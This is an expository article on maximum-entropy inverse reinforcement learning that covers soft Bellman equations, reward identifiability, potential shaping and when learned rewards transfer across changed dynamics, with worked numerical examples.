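# When a reward learned by maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning can be separated from the environment's dynamics

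## Demonstrations, rewards and the maximum-entropy model of the expert

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what an agent wants from its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which scores states or moves, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. The inverse problem starts from behaviour, usually an expert's demonstrations, and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Engineers use it when a task is easy to perform but hard to score. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives walking and driving as examples. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe the largest published application they know of, which used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer travellers' route preferences with a reward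 function of 360 million parameters.

Any reward that reproduces the expert's behaviour is enough to copy the expert in the same surroundings, but it may not predict what the expert would do in different ones. A commuter who crosses a bridge every morning may enjoy the bridge or may only want to reach the far bank, and these explanations predict different behaviour once a ferry opens. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, compare this problem to the economist Robert Lucas's critique of policy evaluation, which holds that people adjust their decisions when the rules change, so a pattern fitted under the old rules can fail under the new ones. Valid predictions therefore require the rewards that people actually face.

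### The decision process and its rewards

The standard setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, transition probabilities T(s'|s,a), a reward r, and a discount γ. T(s'|s,a) is the probability of moving to state s' after taking action a in state s, and these probabilities are the environment's dynamics. The discount is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability that an agent takes action a in state s.

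*A Practitioner's Guide to Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Heim, 2019) illustrates states, actions, dynamics and rewards with ships heading for a port. The state is a ship's position on a grid, and the actions are the four compass directions. If the dynamics are deterministic, steering north from a given square always leads to the same next square. If they are random, the ship may stay where it is or advance one or two squares, each with its own probability. The reward is higher for moves that bring the ship into port.

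The reward can take three forms. A state-only reward r(s) depends on where the agent is. A reward r(s,a) also depends on the action, so it can penalise fuel use. The most general form, r(s,a,s'), depends on the next state as well, so it can penalise running aground. Cao and colleagues note that in a fixed environment this third form adds nothing to r(s,a). An agent that maximises expected reward responds only to the average of r(s,a,s') over the possible next states, and that average is a function of s and a.

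But this averaging uses the dynamics. Suppose running aground has a reward of −10 and steering north grounds the ship with probability 0.1, so the averaged reward for steering north is −1. If the currents shift and the probability rises to 0.3, the averaged reward falls to −3, even though the captain dislikes running aground as much as before. A reward of the form r(s,a) can therefore depend on the old environment's dynamics before any learning takes place.

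### The entropy-regularised expert

A conventional optimal agent maximises the expected sum of discounted rewards. The maximum-entropy model adds a bonus for randomising. Its expert chooses π to maximise

E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ,aₜ) + λH(π(·|sₜ)) ) ],

where H(π(·|s)) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s) is the entropy of the action choice, which is zero when the expert always takes one action and largest when all actions are equally likely. The weight λ sets how much randomness is worth in units of reward.

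Three equations describe the solution. Let V(s) be the best attainable value of the objective from state s. The value of taking action a first and behaving optimally afterwards is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the action leads:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s')].

In state s the expert then has to choose probabilities that maximise Σₐ π(a|s)Q(s,a) + λH(π(·|s)), subject to their summing to one. Setting the derivative with respect to π(a|s) to zero, with a multiplier η for the constraint, gives Q(s,a) − λ log π(a|s) − λ − η = 0. Only the first two terms vary with the action, so π(a|s) is proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/λ). Dividing by the sum over actions makes the probabilities add up to one, and putting them back into the objective gives its maximum:

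V(s) = λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/λ).

The choice rule then takes a compact form:

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ).

These are the soft Bellman equations. They are called soft because the log-sum-exp in the second one is a smoothed version of the maximum over actions in the standard Bellman equations. Q and V are defined in terms of each other, so the existence and uniqueness of a solution need proof. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves for λ = 1 that updating any two guesses at Q once reduces the largest difference between them to at most γ times its previous size. The equations therefore have exactly one bounded solution, and repeated updates from any starting guess converge to it. The soft advantage of an action, Q(s,a) − V(s), equals λ times the log-probability that the expert takes that action in state s.

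Suppose an expert steering a ship reaches a fork and can go north or east, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. Going north gives an immediate reward of 0.2 and leads to a state with value 2, so Q = 0.2 + 0.9 × 2 = 2. Going east gives an immediate reward of 1 and leads to a state with value 0, so Q = 1. The expert goes north with probability e²/(e² + e¹) = 7.389/10.107, or about 0.73. The value of the fork is log 10.107, about 2.31, which exceeds the larger Q-value because it includes the entropy bonus. With λ = 0.5 the probability of going north would be about 0.88, and it approaches 1 as λ falls towards zero.

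### What choice probabilities add

Without the entropy term the ship would go north every time, and it would do so whether north was better by 1, by 1,000 or by a thousandth. An observer learns which action is best and nothing about the margin. Cao and colleagues point out how little this pins down. A constant reward makes every action optimal, so it is consistent with any behaviour at all. Another reward that always fits pays one fixed positive amount for the observed action in each state and nothing for the others. (They let the payment differ from state to state, which is too generous: a large enough payment in one state could draw the agent away from the observed action in another.)

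The randomising expert leaves more to work with. Dividing one choice probability by another cancels V(s), so that

λ log( π(a|s)/π(b|s) ) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b).

At the fork, log(0.731/0.269) = 1, which is exactly the difference between the two Q-values. We can recover it exactly because the model specifies how the difference in Q-values determines the ratio of action frequencies, and because we know λ. Without λ, the frequencies give the difference only as a multiple of λ. The Q-values measure long-run value. Going north gives a smaller immediate reward than going east, but the captain prefers it because of where it leads. An observer who sees only the choices at the fork cannot distinguish this captain from one who receives an immediate reward of 2 for going north or 1 for going east, and no reward afterwards.

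The entropy term also gives every action a positive probability, so the model can allow for mistakes in a demonstration. Gleave and Toyer consider this important for modelling people.

Econometricians derived the same equations from different assumptions, under the name dynamic discrete choice. As Rawat and Rust explain, an optimal policy without an entropy term almost always picks a single action in each state, while the choices in real data vary. Econometricians account for this variation by assuming that the decision-maker sees something the observer does not, usually a random shock to each action's payoff. The decision-maker then takes the action with the highest total. If the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve) with mean zero and unit scale, the probability that an action has the highest total is exactly its maximum-entropy choice probability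 with λ = 1. Kang proves that the two models then share the same Q and the same policy, so no amount of data on states and actions could distinguish them. A shock with a non-zero mean shifts every Q by the same constant and does not change the policy.

Because of the equivalence, researchers in each field can use the other's results about recovering rewards, although their purposes differ. Machine learning researchers mostly want to train agents from demonstrations. Econometricians want to forecast the effects of changes that have no precedent. Rawat and Rust give the example of a model used to estimate Danish consumers' preferences under very high taxes on new cars, and then to compute what would happen under other tax rates.

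### Whole trajectories and single decisions

Two models in this literature are called maximum entropy. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) places one probability distribution over entire trajectories. In its simplest form, a trajectory's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. When transitions are random, the common extension multiplies this exponential by the probability of each transition that occurred. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) handles information that arrives step by step. The objective above uses causal entropy, which adds up the randomness of each action given only what the agent knows when it acts.

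The 2010 version began as an inference rule. It selects the policy with the highest causal entropy among all those that match the expert's average feature counts (how often the expert passes through a shipping lane, for instance). Gleave and Toyer derive the soft Bellman equations from this constrained optimisation and show that the Lagrange multipliers for the matching constraints are the weights of a linear reward. One can therefore read the model either as a description of a noisy expert or as a cautious way to choose among policies that match the feature counts.

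The trajectory model and the causal model differ when the environment is random. The entropy of a whole trajectory is the causal entropy plus the entropy of the transitions, so maximising it favours actions with uncertain outcomes. Gleave and Toyer illustrate this with an agent that can take a sure route to a goal or a shortcut that ends in disaster half the time. In a one-step version, suppose the safe action gives a reward of 1 and the gamble gives 3 or −100 with equal probability. The trajectory model gives the safe outcome weight e¹ = 2.72, the lucky outcome ½e³ = 10.04 and the unlucky one almost zero, so lucky gambles should make up 79 per cent of the demonstrations. No policy can achieve that, because a gamble succeeds only half the time. Under the causal model, the Q-values are 1 for the safe action and −48.5 for the gamble, so the expert almost never gambles.

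The disagreement disappears when the dynamics are deterministic. With λ = 1, no discounting, a fixed starting state and a fixed number of steps, each action has probability exp(r(s,a) + V(s') − V(s)), where s' is the only possible next state and V is computed for the steps that remain. When these probabilities are multiplied along a trajectory, the intermediate values of V cancel. The product is the exponential of the total reward divided by exp(V(s₀)), and this divisor is the same for all trajectories. This is the 2008 formula. Gleave and Toyer extend the result to discounted problems by giving later choices less weight in the likelihood.

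Cao and colleagues also criticise the trajectory model. An entropy-regularised expert generates trajectories whose probability is a product of terms T(s'|s,a)π(a|s). The trajectory model replaces π(a|s) with exp(r(s,a)). Matching the two term by term makes π(a|s) proportional to exp(r(s,a)), but the expert's actual rule uses Q(s,a) in place of r(s,a). The two rules coincide if V is the same in every state, so that it makes no difference where an action leads. They conclude that many methods "make the tacit assumption that the demonstrator agent is myopic".

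That is compatible with the deterministic case, where the trajectory model reproduces a far-sighted expert exactly, because the fit can return a reward other than the true one. In a deterministic environment the true reward and the function log π(a|s) give every trajectory the same relative probability, because they differ by V(s') − V(s), which cancels along the trajectory. This is a case of potential shaping, the addition of γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to a reward. Matching term by term gives log π(a|s), the reward under which a short-sighted agent would imitate the far-sighted one. When transitions are random, a reward of the form r(s,a) cannot contain the value of the state that actually follows, so the values generally do not cancel. Cao and colleagues show that a version of the trajectory model with time-dependent rewards then recovers the soft advantage Q − V, up to a constant at each step. That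 is the true reward only if V does not vary with the state. Otherwise the learned function includes values that depend on the old dynamics, and it may mislead anyone who applies it to new ones.

### Identification and estimation

A learned reward can be wrong because there was too little data, which is a problem of estimation, or because no amount of data would have been enough, which is a problem of identification. Cao and colleagues separate the two by assuming that the observer watches the expert forever. The expert takes every action with positive probability, so if some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other, every state-action pair recurs infinitely often. The observer can then learn the policy and the dynamics by counting. The share of visits to s on which the expert chose a converges to π(a|s), and the share of those choices that led to s' converges to T(s'|s,a).

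The remaining question is which rewards could have produced the policy π when π, T, γ and λ are known exactly. If several could, a larger dataset or a better optimiser will not show which one the expert has. Algorithms such as AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which fits a reward term and a shaping term together) produce estimates, but the claim that such an estimate approaches the expert's own reward needs an identification result.

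Adding a constant c to the reward everywhere raises every Q and every V by c/(1 − γ), so the soft advantages and the policy do not change. Behaviour alone can therefore identify the reward at best up to a constant, meaning that every reward in the allowed class that explains the behaviour differs from the true one only by the same number added everywhere. This remaining ambiguity is harmless because it does not affect the policy.

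## The rewards that explain the same behaviour

Adding a constant is the simplest of many changes to a reward that leave behaviour the same. Researchers worked out a much larger family of these changes while studying how to speed up reinforcement learning. Learning is slow when rewards are rare, so engineers often add bonuses for signs of progress. A poorly chosen bonus can change what the agent ought to do. If an agent earns a bonus for each step towards a goal and loses nothing for a step away, it may collect more by pacing back and forth than by reaching the goal.

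### Potential shaping

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) showed, as Cao and colleagues restate the theorem, that adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to a reward r leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every decision process without an entropy term. Here Φ can be any function of the state, and is called the potential. The agent gains reward when it enters a state of high potential and loses it when it leaves, so it earns nothing extra by moving back and forth. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) add the converse, that if an added reward does not have this form, an agent can exploit it in some decision process. The slides also describe a pole balanced on a cart, with a potential that falls as the pole tilts. The best policy stays the same, but the agent learns sooner that tipping is bad.

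The theorem works because the extras cancel along a trajectory. Their discounted sum is

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …,

in which every term except −Φ(s₀) appears once with each sign. The agent cannot influence its starting state, so the extras do not favour one policy over another. If an episode stops after n steps, a term γⁿΦ(sₙ) is left over, and it could sway the agent towards one ending or another. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, remove it by setting the potential to zero in terminal states.

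The same holds for the entropy-regularised expert, since the entropy bonus depends on the action probabilities and not on the reward. The soft Bellman equations give a short proof. Let Q and V solve them for the reward r, and try Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s) as the solution for the shaped reward. Subtracting Φ(s) from every action's value lowers the log-sum-exp by exactly Φ(s), so V'(s) = V(s) − Φ(s). The right-hand side of the Bellman equation for the shaped reward is then

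r(s,a) + γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s) + γE[V(s') − Φ(s')] = r(s,a) + γE[V(s')] − Φ(s) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s).

This is Q'(s,a), so the guess satisfies the equation, which has only one bounded solution. Φ(s) cancels in the soft advantage, so Q' − V' equals Q − V. The policy depends only on the soft advantage, so the policy is unchanged. Skalse et al. and Kang both give this argument, although Kang writes the potential with the opposite sign, so that Q rises by Φ. *Reward Shaping*, a chapter of course notes, derives the same shift for optimal values without entropy.

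If the potential Φ equals V, the values under the shaped reward are zero in every state, and that reward, averaged over next states, is λ log π(a|s). With this averaged reward, a short-sighted agent imitates a far-sighted one. The Brown slides recommend potentials close to the optimal value function, because such potentials guide exploration towards good states early.

### The full set of rewards behind one policy

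Shaping produces many rewards with the same policy, but there might be others. Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues settles the matter for rewards of the form r(s,a) in one fixed environment. Take any policy π that gives every action a positive probability, and any function v of the state. There is exactly one reward for which π is the entropy-regularised optimal policy and v is its value function:

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')].

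Every reward that explains the same behaviour has this form. The choice rule makes λ log π(a|s) equal to Q(s,a) − V(s), which is r(s,a) + γE[V(s')] − V(s). Setting V = v and solving for r gives the formula.

It remains to show that this reward really has v as its value function. Let V be its true value function and define g(s) = (V(s) − v(s))/λ, the error in units of λ. Substituting the formula for r into the soft Bellman equation and cancelling terms leaves

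exp(g(s)) = Σₐ π(a|s) exp(γE[g(s')]).

The right-hand side is a weighted average over actions. Each expected error E[g(s')] lies between the smallest and largest values of g, so the average lies between exp(γ min g) and exp(γ max g). At the state where g is smallest, this gives min g ≥ γ min g, so min g cannot be negative when γ is below 1. At the state where g is largest, it gives max g ≤ γ max g, so max g cannot be positive. The error is therefore zero everywhere, and V = v. Cao and colleagues derive the same two bounds using Jensen's inequality.

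To compare any two rewards that explain the policy, we write the formula for v₁ and v₂, then subtract. The term λ log π(a|s) cancels, leaving r₁ − r₂ = γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s), where Φ = v₂ − v₁. This is potential shaping averaged over the next state. In one environment, two rewards of the form r(s,a) therefore yield the same entropy-regularised policy if and only if they differ by averaged shaping. Econometricians had this result much earlier. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with proving it for dynamic discrete choice, and Cao and colleagues with the explicit version for entropy-regularised decision processes.

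Cao and colleagues remark that shaping potentials "do not describe the space of all rewards corresponding to a given policy" when the dynamics are fixed. The remark is correct in two cases, although it seems to contradict the subtraction above, which uses only their own formula. The first case is an expert without an entropy term. Suppose this expert can take two actions in a state, both of which end the episode, with rewards of 1 and 0. Raising the first reward to 5 leaves the optimal action unchanged, but no potential accounts for the change because shaping would have to add the same amount to both rewards. An entropy-regularised expert with λ = 1 would instead raise its probability of taking the better action from 0.73 to 0.993. The second case is rewards that depend on the next state, which have a further freedom.

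The contrast with the noiseless expert can be put exactly. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward r explains a noiseless expert who uses every optimal action if some function Ψ of the state satisfies

E[r(s,a,s') + γΨ(s')] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality for the optimal actions and strict inequality for the rest. Here Ψ is the value function, and the shortfall of a bad action can be any size at all. Theorem 1 can be rearranged into the same shape, with v in place of Ψ, and the shortfall is then −λ log π(a|s). An action that the expert takes one time in a hundred must fall short by 4.6λ. The choice frequencies fix all the shortfalls and leave only the function v open.

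### Counting what remains free

An environment with |S| states and |A| actions has |S||A| rewards of the form r(s,a). The policy supplies |A| − 1 independent numbers in each state, since the probabilities must sum to one. That leaves

|S||A| − |S|(|A| − 1) = |S|

free numbers, which Cao and colleagues identify with the values v(s). No two potentials produce the same shaped reward. If they did, their difference D would satisfy D(s) = γE[D(s')] in every state, and since γ is below 1 the largest absolute value of D could only be zero.

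On a grid of 100 squares with four compass directions, the reward has 400 entries. Behaviour determines 300 combinations of these entries and leaves 100 dimensions free. One of these is harmless, because a constant potential c adds the same amount, (γ − 1)c, to every reward. The other 99 change how the reward varies across states or actions.

The smallest interesting case has two states, X and Y, and two actions. *Stay* keeps the agent where it is, and *move* takes it to the other state. Let the true reward be 0 everywhere, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. The expert is indifferent, so it chooses each action half the time. Now shape the reward with Φ(X) = 0 and Φ(Y) = 1:

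| State | Action | True reward | Shaped reward | Shaped Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | stay | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 6.238 |
| X | move | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 6.238 |
| Y | stay | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1 | 5.238 |
| Y | move | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 | 5.238 |

Under the true reward, the expert collects only the entropy bonus of log 2 = 0.693 per step, so V = 0.693/(1 − 0.9) = 6.931 in both states. Shaping lowers the value of Y by 1, to 5.931. At X, the Q-value of moving is then 0.9 + 0.9 × 5.931 = 6.238, and the Q-value of staying is 0 + 0.9 × 6.931 = 6.238. At Y, the Q-value of staying is −0.1 + 0.9 × 5.931 = 5.238, and the Q-value of moving is −1 + 0.9 × 6.931 = 5.238. The two actions have equal Q-values in each state, so the policy is uniform under the shaped reward, as it is under the true one.

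Every trajectory from X has a total discounted shaped reward of 0, and every trajectory from Y has a total of −1, although the shaped reward read on its own describes an agent that likes going to Y and dislikes leaving. An agent that moves from X to Y gains 0.9, but later losses cancel that gain. If it returns at once, it loses 1 a step later, which discounts to 0.9. If it stays in Y forever, it loses 0.1 at every step, and those losses also add up to 0.9 when discounted to the moment it left X.

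The example has four rewards and two observed probabilities, so two numbers remain free. With x = Φ(X) and y = Φ(Y), the rewards that explain the uniform policy are −0.1x for staying at X, 0.9y − x for moving from X, −0.1y for staying at Y, and 0.9x − y for moving from Y. Setting x = y adds the same constant to all four rewards. If x and y differ, the two states look different to someone reading the learned reward. An observer who knew the reward for staying in each state could solve for x and y, which is the idea behind an anchor action.

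### A habit or a goal

The choice of free function can change what kind of agent the expert appears to be. Cao and colleagues derive the family of rewards consistent with the behaviour of an agent that controls a continuous quantity, with a quadratic reward and normally distributed noise. A quadratic function of the state and action has six coefficients. The policy is a normal distribution whose mean is a straight-line function of the state, so three numbers describe it: a slope, an intercept and a spread. This leaves three degrees of freedom in the reward, one of which is the constant term.

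Consider a helmsman who tries to keep a boat near a marked line. The state s is the boat's distance from the line, with a sign for the side it is on, and the action a is the correction. The next position is s + a plus some random drift. Suppose that the helmsman's corrections follow a normal distribution with mean −s/2 and variance 1, and that γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. If v is zero, Theorem 1 gives, up to a constant, the reward

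r(s,a) = −½(a + s/2)².

This helmsman has a habit of halving the distance and dislikes departing from it. Being far from the line does not trouble him at all. If instead v(s) = −0.278s², the cross-term between s and a disappears, and the formula gives, again up to a constant,

r(s,a) = −0.153s² − 0.25a².

This second helmsman dislikes both distance from the line and effort, and he halves the distance because that is the best compromise. The corrections are the same under both rewards, so most people would call the second reward the better explanation only because of what they believe about helmsmen.

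An inverse reinforcement learning method with an unrestricted reward may well learn only a policy and return it in the form of a reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a common version of the problem, which searches for the reward under which the expert falls least short of the best attainable objective. They prove that if the candidate rewards are all those of the form λ log p(a|s), with p drawn from some class of policies, this search is equivalent to fitting p directly to the expert's choices by maximum likelihood, for finite datasets as well as for unlimited data. The values are zero for every such reward, so the dynamics play no part in the fit.

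Their setting has a fixed number of steps, but the ambiguity remains if the reward can change from step to step. Cao and colleagues show that the same formula then applies at each step, with v(t,s) for the current step and v(t+1,s') for the next. A known reward at the end determines the last of these functions but leaves one free function of the state for every earlier step.

### Rewards that depend on the next state

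The rewards so far have had the form r(s,a). If the reward can also depend on the next state, many more rewards explain the same behaviour, because the expert responds only to the average reward over possible next states.

When the ship steers north, it runs aground with probability 0.1. A reward of −10 for running aground and 0 for staying afloat therefore averages −1. A reward of 8 for running aground and −2 for staying afloat has the same average, since 0.1 × 8 − 0.9 × 2 = −1. As long as the probability stays at 0.1, a captain would steer the same way under either reward, even though the first penalises running aground and the second favours it.

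Skalse and colleagues call this change S'-redistribution. It can alter r(s,a,s') in any way that preserves the expected reward over next states for every state and action. If an action can never lead to some state, the reward for that transition is arbitrary, because it has zero weight in the average. They prove that the reward would still be open to redistribution even if the entire soft Q-function were known. This follows from the Bellman equation, because Q determines V, and Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')] gives only the average reward over next states. If only the policy is known, the reward can also be changed by potential shaping, and they prove that these two kinds of change, alone or combined, account for all the ambiguity.

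Their theorem agrees with the result for r(s,a). Shaping a reward of that form adds a term γΦ(s'), which makes the reward depend on the next state. Replacing γΦ(s') with its average over next states is a redistribution, and it returns the reward to the form r(s,a). Any two rewards in Cao and colleagues' family differ by this averaged shaping.

A reward r(s,a,s') has |S|²|A| entries, but the policy still provides only |S|(|A| − 1) numbers. On the grid of 100 squares, the reward has 40,000 entries and the policy provides 300 numbers, so 39,700 dimensions remain free. In the two-state example, the reward has eight entries and the policy provides two numbers, so six dimensions remain free. Four of these are rewards for transitions that cannot happen, such as staying at X and arriving at Y, and the other two are the potentials.

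Changing the model of the expert's mistakes does not necessarily reduce the ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues consider a "Boltzmann-rational" expert, who computes action values as a perfect planner would, without an entropy bonus, and then chooses actions with softmax probabilities. This policy leaves exactly the same ambiguity as the maximum-entropy policy. Demonstrations leave further ambiguity if some states cannot be reached from the starting states, because the observer never sees the expert choose there.

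Other kinds of data are better at separating one outcome from another. Suppose a judge chooses between two trajectory fragments with probabilities given by a softmax of their total rewards. If one fragment is a single transition and the other is empty, with a total of zero, we can infer the transition's reward from how often the judge chooses it, including whether the captain minds the rocks. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons between fragments determine the reward of every possible transition. If the judge sees only complete trajectories from the starting states, the comparisons cannot rule out shaping by potentials that are equal at all the starting states. They caution that these results depend heavily on the exact form of the judge's errors, because the size of a reward difference is inferred from the error rate.

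Shaping and redistribution both preserve the optimal policy in the environment where the demonstrations took place, with or without the entropy bonus, so the ambiguity they create does not matter for computing an optimal policy there. Skalse and colleagues therefore judge an ambiguity by how the reward will be used, and their guarantee for planning assumes that the transition probabilities stay the same.

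## What it means for a reward to be disentangled from the dynamics

Rewards that explain the same behaviour in one environment can lead to different behaviour once the dynamics change. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017), which introduced AIRL, calls a reward disentangled if it still produces the right behaviour when the dynamics change.

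### Definition 5.1

Let π(a|s; r, T) be the optimal policy for reward r under dynamics T. By Definition 5.1 of Fu and colleagues, a reward r'(s,a,s') is disentangled with respect to a true reward r(s,a,s') and a set of dynamics if, for every T in the set,

π(a|s; r', T) = π(a|s; r, T)

for all states and actions. For the entropy-regularised expert, this is the same as requiring the two soft Q-functions to differ only by some function f(s). That function may change from one T to the next.

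Whether a reward is disentangled depends on the set of dynamics considered. If the set contains only the dynamics of the demonstration environment, every reward that explains the behaviour is disentangled. Enlarging the set can only reduce the number of rewards that qualify, so the set of all possible dynamics gives the strictest definition. Only the dynamics vary within the set, while the states, actions, γ and λ stay fixed.

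Which rewards meet the definition also depends on how the agent chooses actions. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes that multiplying a reward by a positive number never changes which policies are optimal, whatever the dynamics, so 2r is disentangled with respect to r for a noiseless agent. Gleave and Toyer point out that an entropy-regularised agent randomises less when its reward doubles, so 2r is not disentangled for that agent. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the definition to noiseless policies but still require the Q-functions to differ by f(s). This requirement is too strict because a noiseless policy depends only on which action is best in each state.

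### Three states and a swap

Fu and colleagues illustrate the problem with three states, S, A and B. At S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B. A and B each have a single action, which returns the agent to S. The true reward depends only on the state. It is 0 at S, +1 at A and −1 at B, and the agent collects it on leaving the state. They set γ = 1, but the calculation below uses γ = 0.9 and λ = 1.

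Since A and B both lead back to S, their values differ by the difference in their rewards, which is 2. So at S, Q(S,a) − Q(S,b) = 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the expert takes action a with probability e^1.8/(e^1.8 + 1) = 0.858.

Now shape the reward with Φ(S) = 0, Φ(A) = 1 and Φ(B) = −1, and record the result as a function of state and action:

- Action a at S gives 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9.
- Action b at S gives 0 + 0.9 × (−1) − 0 = −0.9.
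- Returning from A gives 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = 0.
- Returning from B gives −1 + 0.9 × 0 + 1 = 0.

The reward has moved from the states A and B to the actions that used to lead to them. A and B now have the same value, but the immediate rewards at S differ by 1.8, so the agent still takes action a with probability 0.858.

Suppose the dynamics change so that a leads to B and b leads to A. An agent with the true reward switches to b and reaches A with probability 0.858. An agent with the shaped reward still receives 0.9 for action a, so it goes to B with probability 0.858. The true reward after each visit to S averages +0.72 for the first agent and −0.72 for the second.

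The swap caused harm because the shaped reward had been reduced to a table over states and actions. The entry for action a contains Φ(A) because a led to A in training. If the reward had kept the form r'(s,a,s'), it would give 0.9 for moving from S to A by either action, and the swap would do no harm. But the demonstrations never show action a leading to B, so they don't constrain r'(S,a,B). Gleave and Toyer warn that two rewards with the same policy need not be related by shaping on transitions that are impossible under the training dynamics. A learned r'(s,a,s') could fit the demonstrations perfectly and still give 0.9 when action a leads from S to B.

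### The soft advantage as a reward

With λ = 1, the soft advantage is log π(a|s). Used as a reward, it reproduces all of the expert's choice probabilities, so no other reward can fit the behaviour better. It also reproduces them under any other dynamics, because V'(s) = log Σₐ π(a|s) = log 1 = 0 solves the soft Bellman equations for this reward whatever T is. Since every state has value zero, where an action leads doesn't affect the agent's choice. In the three-state example, the soft advantage is −0.153 for action a and −1.953 for action b, and the agent takes a with probability 0.858 before and after the swap.

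An agent that optimises the advantage as its reward in a new environment behaves like one that copies the old policy, but needs more computation. The advantage contains the expert's solution to a planning problem in the old environment. Fu and colleagues call it a "heavily *entangled* reward".

They found the same effect in experiments. In one, they generated random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, where the true reward was 1 for acting in one particular state and 0 elsewhere. AIRL recovered this reward when its reward term could depend only on the state, but returned a shaped advantage when the term could also depend on the action. They then drew new transition probabilities and optimised both learned rewards. The state-only reward gave optimal performance, while the other did only slightly better than random actions.

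In another experiment, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze. The wall was moved between training and testing, so that the way around it changed from the left to the right. The rewards that depended on actions encouraged the old path, which the wall now blocked. The point reached the goal consistently only with a state-only reward learned by AIRL.

### Identified, state-only and transferable

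Despite these results, a state-only reward is not automatically disentangled, as the three-state example shows. If the reward at S rises from 0 to 5 and the rewards at A and B stay the same, the agent's choice does not change, because it collects the 5 at S whichever action it takes and both actions bring it back to S two steps later. The new reward is state-only, explains the demonstrations perfectly, and still produces the correct behavior after the swap.

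Now suppose action b stops working and leaves the agent at S. Under the true reward, A is worth 8.12 and S is worth 7.91, so the agent takes action a slightly more than half the time. With a reward of 5 at S, the agent stays there almost all the time. The table gives the probability of action a at S, computed from the soft Bellman equations, under five rewards and three sets of dynamics.

| Reward | Original dynamics | a and b swapped | b stays at S |
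|---|---|---|---|
| True reward r(s) | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.55 |
| Shaped reward r'(s,a,s') | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.55 |
| Shaped reward tabulated as r'(s,a) | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Soft advantage | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| State-only, with 5 at S | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

A reward is disentangled with respect to a set of columns if it matches the true reward in all of them. The state-only reward with 5 at S is disentangled with respect to the original and swapped dynamics, but not once the set includes the third column. A successful transfer to one new environment is therefore weak evidence that the reward will transfer to others. A reward can also be good enough for a particular new environment without being disentangled, because the definition requires exactly the same policy, and a small error in the probabilities may reduce the return only slightly. Fu and colleagues mention a version of the definition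 that would tolerate some suboptimality, but leave it to future work.

Identification is a property of a problem rather than of a single reward. Demonstrations in the three-state environment do not identify even a state-only reward up to a constant, because the reward at S can take any value. (The decomposability condition in Theorem 5.1 of Fu and colleagues excludes such cases.) If the reward is identified up to a constant and the constant is harmless, any reward an algorithm returns will be disentangled for all dynamics. Zhang and colleagues argue that a reward should be identified up to a constant for better transfer. This is sufficient but not necessary, since the shaped reward r'(s,a,s') differs from the true one by more than a constant and still produces the same policy as the true reward in every column.

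### Does a disentangled reward have to be state-only?

Fu and colleagues state in Theorem 5.2 that a reward r'(s,a,s') disentangled for all dynamics must depend only on the state. They use this theorem and Theorem 5.1 to argue for learning state-only rewards.

The theorem is correct if the true reward is state-only and the learned reward has the form r'(s,a). Two sets of dynamics are enough to show this. In the first, every action leaves the agent in the same state. Under the true reward r(s), all actions are equally good, so the expert chooses uniformly among them. The learned reward can produce the same policy only if r'(s,a) + γV'(s) is equal for all actions, so r' cannot depend on the action.

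For the other set, the states form a circle, and one action stays in the current state while the rest move to the next. Two rewards with the same policy differ by averaged shaping, so r'(s) − r(s) = γΦ(s') − Φ(s) must hold both when s' is s and when s' is the next state. Neighbouring states therefore have the same potential, which makes the potential constant around the circle, so the learned reward equals r(s) plus a constant.

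But the theorem is false as worded, for rewards of the form r'(s,a,s'). A counterexample is r(s) + γΦ(s') − Φ(s), which depends on the next state whenever Φ is not constant. This reward is disentangled for all dynamics, because the proof that shaping preserves the soft-optimal policy holds for any T. Fu and colleagues' proof relies on the three-state example, where the reward that fails has the form r'(s,a). Earlier in the paper, they claim that any shaped reward r'(s,a,s') with a non-zero potential will fail under some change of dynamics, but their illustration also uses a reward of the form r'(s,a), with the next state under the old dynamics built in.

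The wording also allows any true reward, including one that is not state-only. For example, a captain who dislikes burning fuel has a true reward r(s,a) that depends on the action. This reward is disentangled from itself under all dynamics, because identical rewards give the same policy.

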